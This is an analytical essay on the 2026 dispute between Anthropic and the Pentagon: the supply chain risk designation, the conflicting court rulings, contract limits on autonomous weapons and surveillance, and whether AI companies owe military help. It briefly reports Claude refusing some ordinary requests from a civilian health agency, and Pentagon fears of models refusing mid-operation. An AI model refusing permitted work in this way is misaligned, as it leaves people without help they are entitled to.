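The Pentagon wrote down its reasons afterwards. Its rules required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo instead. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying they were "very close".

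### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information technology product |
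| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had partly attributed the growing risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo, which made this conclusion easier to reach. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, and that open disagreement about a contract is not sabotage.

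The government's technical case changed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with future versions. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that many other software suppliers could try the same thing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings are hard to inspect, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

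The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On this reading, Anthropic openly manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks.

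Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a website that covers AI disputes, quotes more of the court's reasoning. Anthropic had told the court it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. The majority also ruled that any failure to give notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since argued its case to Hegseth and lost.

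Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law must mean something hostile and deceptive, like the terms it follows, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. Frazier (2026), *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the record of what Congress intended also contradicts the majority.

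The change from "an adversary" to "any person" gives the majority some support, because Congress could have repeated the narrower phrase. But Henderson's reading explains the rest of the list better. Almost every software company controls what its product will do, so many of them could be supply chain risks under the majority's definition.

The two decisions are partly compatible. The Bot Mutiny article notes that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 law. They conflict over why the government acted. Katsas found that Hegseth excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Both motives may have played a part. The rejected term explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that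 no statute authorised that order.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the San Francisco ruling.

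For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Contractors can still use Claude for other business, but some may not take the risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected officials should set the limits on military use. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws that limit what those forces may do. In its view, if a company adds its own limits, "unelected tech executives", as Hegseth called them, gain power over decisions that belong to the government. The Pentagon also worries that a supplier's restrictions could make an operation fail.

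Amodei accepted in his refusal that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The disagreement is over whether refusing to supply a product for a certain use is itself a military decision. Usually it is not, because the government can still use force as it chooses and find another supplier.

That freedom means less once an army depends on the product. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of "mission-critical" AI keeping control over lawful military uses. His objection was stronger when Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks than it is now that the Pentagon can choose among several.

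Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The government's two main examples are weak evidence for this concern, because neither involved a restriction that stopped a military operation. In the first, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. In the second, an Anthropic executive asked about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the raid on Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

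Training can make a model refuse a request that nobody thought to test, and a commander could still reasonably worry that a refusal during an attack could get people killed. Every lab's models carry this risk, including those that replaced Claude, so it is a good reason to test models thoroughly and keep a backup, but not to single out one company.

### Whether a contract limit is a veto

A contractual limit gives a company little control over military operations. Officers know about the limit before they plan an attack, and they can use another tool. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or switch Claude off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy "a purely contractual limit". If Anthropic learned of a violation, it could complain or stop supplying new versions, but it could not stop an attack in progress.

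A company would have a veto if commanders needed its permission for particular operations. Michael says Anthropic proposed something like this on 4 December 2025, when its leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic has denied wanting any role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought one beyond the usage limits. If Michael's account is accurate, though, his objection is sound, because an officer facing a missile attack should not have to call a company for permission to respond.

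An absolute ban would therefore have given Anthropic less power over operations than a ban with exceptions that only Anthropic could grant. The contract could instead define the exceptions and let a senior official decide when they apply, with a report to Congress or the company afterwards. Anthropic would keep a general limit on the use of its product, and nobody outside the chain of command would make decisions during a battle.

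### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic rejected, which allows use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI's published terms bar its models from directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could narrow this limit by changing its own policy, while Anthropic's exception would have applied regardless of Pentagon policy. OpenAI later added wording against domestic surveillance, which brought its terms closer to Anthropic's on that point.

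In practice, OpenAI may have more control over how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic had. If OpenAI hosts the models and monitors the work, as it says, it might be able to interrupt a task, which Anthropic could not do after handing over a model.

If OpenAI's description is right, fear of interference cannot fully explain why the Pentagon welcomed OpenAI and excluded Anthropic. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about the principle that the law, not the supplier, sets the outer limit on military use. OpenAI accepted that principle and relied on technical safeguards, while Anthropic, which had little technical control, would not accept it.

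### Reliability and autonomous weapons

Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are not reliable enough. Even a small error rate can be disastrous when most of the objects a model classifies are not targets. Suppose a model examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and classifies 99% of each type correctly. It will identify 99 of the military vehicles, but it will also mistake 99 civilian vehicles for military ones. A weapon that attacked every vehicle classified as military would hit as many civilian vehicles as military ones. If a person reviewed the targets first and caught nine out of ten mistakes, the weapon would still hit about ten civilian vehicles.

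The example is hypothetical, and people make mistakes too. The Pentagon can also reply that it tests its own weapons and can better judge whether they are ready. Anthropic knows less about combat than the Pentagon does, but more about how its own models fail. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from knowledge of Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes". He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and says it did not accept. Joint tests with an agreed error rate would have given both sides a way to decide when the limit should end.

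A weak point in Anthropic's position is that it allowed Claude to help rank targets as long as a person made the final decision. If an officer approves each target after a few seconds, that is not much safer than a weapon that chooses its own targets. A useful limit would have to cover how carefully people review targets, as well as require that they do.

### Whether "lawful" is a stable limit

Anthropic objects to mass surveillance because, in Amodei's view, the law does not yet adequately cover what AI can do with purchased data. He also warned Michael that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If the Pentagon has no plans for such surveillance, this limit would barely restrict its work.

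What the "any lawful use" clause permits depends on who decides what is lawful. The executive branch usually decides first, often in secret. From 2006, the National Security Agency collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls under a law that covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court approved the programme, and the public learned of it in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it. A company bound by "any lawful use" would have had little basis to object during the nine years before that ruling.

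In the more recent dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had no statutory basis, yet it stood for almost four weeks before Lin blocked it. Hegseth issued the ban in the same post in which he demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for "every LAWFUL purpose".

Some of the rules on autonomous weapons are also easy to change. The main American rule is a Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. The Pentagon's internal oversight has also been limited. According to a Government Accountability Office report that Bot Mutiny summarises, the department's Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Only three of ten authorised posts for responsible AI were filled in February 2026.

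Company limits are not very stable either. Google and OpenAI both dropped earlier bans on military work, and a new chief executive could drop Anthropic's. Voters cannot remove a chief executive. Companies also have to interpret vague words such as "mass", just as governments do, and Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was respecting its terms. A company's limit is therefore best seen as a weak extra safeguard. It gives officials another reason to hesitate, and it can make a disagreement public before the courts or Congress would otherwise hear of it.

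### Whether punishing a supplier weakens deterrence

Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the armed forces, so a supporter of military AI might expect the punishment to weaken deterrence. The most direct harm, the loss of Claude, seems to have been modest because the Pentagon replaced it within months. The harm could be greater if other companies decide that working with the Pentagon is too risky. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions, if they took full effect, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers sided with Anthropic in court.

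So far, the government's actions do not seem to have driven suppliers away. Eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use" in May, after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The punishment may even have helped the Pentagon get the terms it wanted. The Pentagon could also argue that an army deters better when it knows its suppliers will not object during a war.

A less visible risk is that companies may keep quiet about their models' weaknesses. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Anthropic had said that its product was not good enough for a particular military task, which commanders need to know. If suppliers learn that such warnings can lead to a designation, the Pentagon may hear about problems only after a weapon has failed. That would harm deterrence more than losing any one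 model, although there is no public evidence yet that suppliers have withheld warnings.

The Pentagon could have avoided most of these problems by ending the contract and buying elsewhere. Amodei had offered several times to help with the transition. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, so the Pentagon did not need to call Anthropic a national security risk to stop using Claude. The Pentagon says ordinary purchasing rules would not have kept Claude out of its contractors' work. Lin replied that Michael's memo did not mention this concern and that existing rules seem to deal with risky subcontractors.

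### Rules from Congress

The democratic argument against company limits also supports involving Congress. Members of Congress are elected too, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. A law would apply to every supplier, so no company would lose business to a less cautious rival by insisting on the same limit. The law would also cover the Pentagon's use of open-weight models or models it built itself, which no company's contract could cover.

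Members of Congress proposed relevant rules before this dispute began. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. This is close to Amodei's main example of a gap in the law. The House passed the bill in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. A 2023 bill would have barred using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. It did not cover conventional weapons, which are the subject of Anthropic's other limit.

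For conventional weapons, Congress could write the Pentagon's directive into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer change it alone. It could also require realistic tests, a maximum error rate and a named official's approval before a fully autonomous weapon enters service. Such a law would address Anthropic's concern about reliability without permanently banning these weapons, and it would leave decisions about particular attacks to commanders.

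Congress legislates slowly, and a fixed rule could soon be out of date. Broad wording can also lead to results that legislators did not expect, as Henderson thinks happened with the 2018 law. A law on military AI would therefore need precise definitions and regular review. Members of Congress with security clearances would also need access to records of how the armed forces use the models, because much of that use is classified and neither the public nor the supplier can see it.

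## Whether AI companies have a moral duty to contribute

The last premise of the argument for support is that no moral or practical cost outweighs helping. Even if that is true, it does not follow that AI companies have to help. A doctor who volunteers in a war zone may do far more good than harm, but most people would not blame one who stayed at home. Discussions of what AI companies owe their governments often mix up three claims:

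1. AI companies may help, because helping is not wrong.
2. They ought to help, because declining would be wrong.
3. They wrong their country by refusing, because it has a claim on their help, as a lender has on a borrower.

The argument's conclusion that labs should help depends on the second claim. A government would need the third to justify punishing a lab that refuses. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth takes a still stronger view, which Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) summarises as a duty to support national defence "without conditions".

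### Arguments for a duty

The simplest argument for a duty is that democracies are worth defending. Suppose a war would kill 100,000 people, and a company's help would lower its chance from 5% to 4.9%. That would save 100 lives on average, which is a good reason to help. But nobody can estimate the effect that precisely, and it may be close to zero if another company would supply a similar model. A company can also help defend a democracy without working on weapons, for example by protecting its models from theft or fixing flaws in the software that hospitals use. The argument therefore supports a duty to contribute in some way, but the company can choose how.

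In *The Technological Republic*, Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska write that Silicon Valley's engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in the nation's defence. Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief* (2026) calls this a "moral debt" to the country that made the industry's rise possible. For a time after the Second World War, Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles, and the Air Force supported early research on how people and computers could work together. In *America's Discontent with Democracy*, a review of Karp and Zamiska's book, Dessauer (2025) credits government agencies with helping to build the internet, GPS and self-driving cars.

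The history is sound, but it doesn't clearly create this particular obligation. Taxpayers paid for the early internet, and companies pay taxes too. Airlines, banks and online shops depend on the internet or GPS, and few people think they all owe the Pentagon their best products. Karp and Zamiska also attribute Silicon Valley's success to the protection of individual rights against the state. If a company has an obligation because of that protection, helping the state spy on its citizens would be a poor way to meet it.

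Some Trump voters told Change Research that a company that takes money from the Pentagon should let the Pentagon use its product freely. But a contract obliges a company only to meet its terms, and Anthropic's contract had included the company's two limits from the start.

A company would wrong its country more clearly by helping an adversary. According to Quillette (2025), the investor Peter Thiel accused Google of doing this by researching AI in China, arguing that China requires companies to share such research with the PLA. His argument probably overstates how compulsory China's military-civil fusion is, since the policy relies heavily on funding and contracts. In any case, a company does not help a rival merely by declining to help its own government.

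Another argument is that a careful company should take part because the Pentagon would otherwise buy from a careless one. However, almost any supplier can believe it is the careful one, and care makes a difference only if the company keeps some control. In Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock says Google's contract obliges it to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. A company that agrees to this offers little more protection than a careless one. The argument therefore justifies supplying AI with limits on its use better than it justifies supplying AI for any lawful use.

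### Arguments against helping

One objection is complicity, or sharing the blame for a wrong by knowingly contributing to it. A company that supplies the Pentagon to deter China usually can't restrict its model to that purpose, and officers may use it in a war that the company's staff consider unjust. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) quotes Sofia Liguori, who left over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and objected to technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Alex Turner, another former DeepMind researcher, doubts that a limit to lawful uses would help. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner cites the Pentagon's claim that it was legal to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela, most of whom Turner thinks were probably innocent fishermen.

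A supporter of military AI can reply that people rarely blame taxpayers and food suppliers, who also contribute to unjust wars. Blame depends on how much the contribution matters, how easily the contributor could have foreseen the wrong, and whether they could have stopped. A company whose model ranks targets contributes much more directly than one whose model fixes software flaws. Complicity is therefore a strong objection to helping with targeting but a weak one to helping with cyber defence.

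Governments can also turn tools built against foreign enemies on their own citizens. Turner began campaigning inside Google after Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people in January 2026, and learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quotes worker groups that asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies.

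This is a greater danger with general-purpose models than with most weapons. An anti-ship missile is of little use against a protest, but a model that summarises intercepted Chinese messages can summarise American ones just as well. The best reply is that laws and contracts should forbid domestic use so that the country can keep the foreign use, but this works only if someone can enforce the limits. Experts told Nolan that Google's contract includes wording that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, but does not require the Pentagon to comply.

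Critics also fear that military AI will concentrate power, which Amodei describes as having too few "fingers on the button". Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes a letter in which Google employees warned their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI systems "can centralize power". But refusing to help also leaves power concentrated, because the company's own unelected leaders keep control of the model. Amodei suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive, and public promises by AI companies not to stockpile military hardware or use their products as propaganda. These measures would address the problem more directly than refusing to help.

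Finally, companies have obligations to people in other countries. Liguori is an Italian who lives in London, and her early work at DeepMind was on electricity grids. She has no special duty to defend the United States. An employer may change its business, and employees who object can resign, but leaving can bring lasting restrictions. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she is not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. A company that takes on military work at least owes its staff honest information about it and a chance to work on something else. It also owes users abroad the privacy it promised them, even if its own government wants their information.

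None of these objections shows that all military help is wrong. Companies can ethically help with cyber defence and many kinds of intelligence analysis, and they have a good reason to contribute something. The claim that they wrong their country by refusing has much less support, because it depends mostly on the argument from debt.

### Amodei's rule

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate". He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because democracies could use both to defend themselves, so he calls for extreme care rather than a ban.

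The rule is appealing because a country that gave up its freedoms to win a war would have lost much of what it was fighting for. But autocracies also have armies, spies and radar, so "more like" cannot cover every resemblance. The phrase could refer to how a government treats its own citizens, or to how it treats anyone.

Suppose an American agency used AI to read the private messages of everyone in China. If the rule protects only a government's own citizens, it allows this, and Amodei does want intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. If the rule protects everyone, it forbids this, because the agency would be doing what makes China's surveillance state objectionable, and the people it watched could not vote in American elections. Amodei also writes that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, and he does not exempt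 surveillance of foreigners. The agency would also collect messages from Americans who write to people in China. A sensible version of the rule would let the agency watch military units and officials, but not a whole population.

AI could also be used to persuade the Chinese public to oppose an invasion of Taiwan. A democracy can tell people true facts that their government censors without becoming more autocratic, but it would become more autocratic if it ran millions of fake online friends that learned each person's weaknesses, even if the aim was peace. A true message from a fake Chinese citizen is harder to judge, and Amodei's ban on mass propaganda does not settle the question because he is mainly concerned with leaders who use propaganda to control their own people.

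Autonomous defence against drones is easier to judge. These systems shoot down incoming drones without waiting for approval, because a person may not have time to approve each shot. They attack machines, usually in a small area, and few people would say that having one makes a city more autocratic. The rule therefore allows them, though Anthropic's contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons might not, depending on how the contract defines such weapons. Reliability still matters, because a system could mistake an airliner for a drone and shoot it down.

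Amodei's rule also does not cover unjust wars. A democracy can attack another country for bad reasons after free elections and open debate, without becoming more autocratic. The rule is a useful test for abuses of power at home, but a company worried about complicity also needs a test for unjust wars.

### Employee letters and resignations

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). Turner also collected about 250 signatures at Google for a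 petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, as part of an effort to prevent a deal with the Pentagon.

Google signed the deal in April anyway. Close to 600 employees had signed the letter to Pichai, and a DeepMind researcher said the total later reached about 1,000. That is a large protest, but a small share of Google's workforce of well over 100,000. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the American military. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, said that layoffs had since weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. In May, DeepMind employees turned to a union to try to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI, according to Fortune (2026).

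Others resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left in March. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a director at Google, left in June over its military contracts. Turner and Liguori also left, as did Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Dean, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, left in August, but Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal.

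The protests may have hurt Google even though they did not stop the contract. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, which some company sources attributed partly to low morale. It is unclear how much of the low morale was due to military work.

The number of signatures cannot show who is right. The employees' accounts of what Google gave up in its contract are more useful, because they bear on whether a careful supplier can still make a difference. The February letter was close to Anthropic's position, since it objected to two uses and not to all military work. Mayrhofer's objection was broader. Business Today (2026) quotes him saying that he is a pacifist and will not personally work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. Even if a company had a duty to help, it could respect that view, because the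 duty does not have to fall on every engineer. Many countries with conscription let pacifists do other work.

### Public opinion

Most Americans do not seem to believe in an unconditional duty. In Change Research's March survey of 1,541 registered voters, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats preferred Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans preferred Hegseth by 62% to 14%. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a February poll of 1,976 adults for the technology think tank ITIF, found that 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% would make them give the military full access.

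Polls for two advocacy groups had similar results. In Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 53% of voters said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted military access. In a poll for ARI (2026), 66% wanted the military to have safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These views could change, since 56% of respondents in ITIF's poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

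Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) finds that Americans want a stronger military that can deter aggression. They are more doubtful about giving AI a large part in it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. The youngest adults opposed it by 69% to 24%. ITIF found that 71% wanted the United States to research and develop AI-controlled weapons, even if it chose not to deploy them, but only 21% wanted deployment. Keeping these weapons in the laboratory would limit their value for deterrence, because an enemy would have less to fear from them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider keeping AI under human control highly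 important for the government's AI policy, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China.

Confidence in the people who would make these decisions is also low. *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reports that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military fell from 70% in 2018 to 41% in 2026. In a September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the public should not rely on either organization to act in its interest, and that new laws should set the limits. Polls cannot settle whether companies have a duty to contribute, but these make it hard to claim that a company defies the public by setting limits.

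### The charge of self-interest

AI companies can benefit from fear of China, which helps them win defence contracts and gives them an argument against regulation. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, written before Donald Trump returned to office, reports that Meta had spent more than $85 million on a campaign against AI regulation. The campaign paid for advertisements that called such regulation "pro-China legislation". Karp and Zamiska have an interest too, because Palantir sells software to armed forces.

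The argument may be true despite this motive, but the motive is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. American and British government testers have found that Chinese models are only months behind. Amodei's forecast of an unbeatable drone swarm has no comparable support, so his company's interests matter more when judging it.

Anthropic risked billions of dollars by refusing the Pentagon's terms, which is some evidence that its stated principles are sincere. But the refusal also brought it customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reported that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time. Anthropic also supports export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. Its conduct is therefore consistent with both sincere concern and commercial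 interest.

The charge is most damaging when a company uses competition with China to oppose regulation, because the argument for support does not justify that opposition. A democracy can want strong AI and still require safety tests. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. A company that cites China in opposing a rule should have to show that this rule would reduce the United States' lead enough to matter.

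### Whether Chinese labs would have the same duty

Most of the argument for supporting military deterrence also applies to Chinese labs, so if it gives American labs a duty to help the Pentagon, it seems to give Chinese labs a duty to help the PLA.

The argument from debt is especially vulnerable to this objection. Chinese labs have also benefited from public universities, research funding and infrastructure, so they would owe Beijing a similar debt. Karp and Zamiska could answer that companies owe this debt in return for the protection of individual rights, but the debt would then depend on how a government behaves and not just on what it has paid for.

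One possible response is that engineers in any country may help defend their own. This is plausible for purely defensive work, such as fixing software flaws in Chinese hospitals or protecting China's nuclear forces from a surprise attack. But American planners most want to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and a Chinese lab that helped prepare an invasion would make such an attack more likely. Even if Beijing called the invasion defensive, it would be imposing its rule on Taiwan by force.

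Another response is that the US government is more accountable than China's. Amodei points out that China has used AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs, and that the Chinese people have no say in what their government does. American engineers can vote, sue the government and publish letters of protest. Chinese engineers have much less freedom to object, so they are also less to blame if they comply.

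These differences justify treating the two cases separately, but they also make American labs' duty conditional. Amodei accepts that safeguards are eroding in some democracies. If an American government ignored the courts or started wars of aggression, its claim on the labs' help would weaken for the same reasons that Beijing's claim is weak now.
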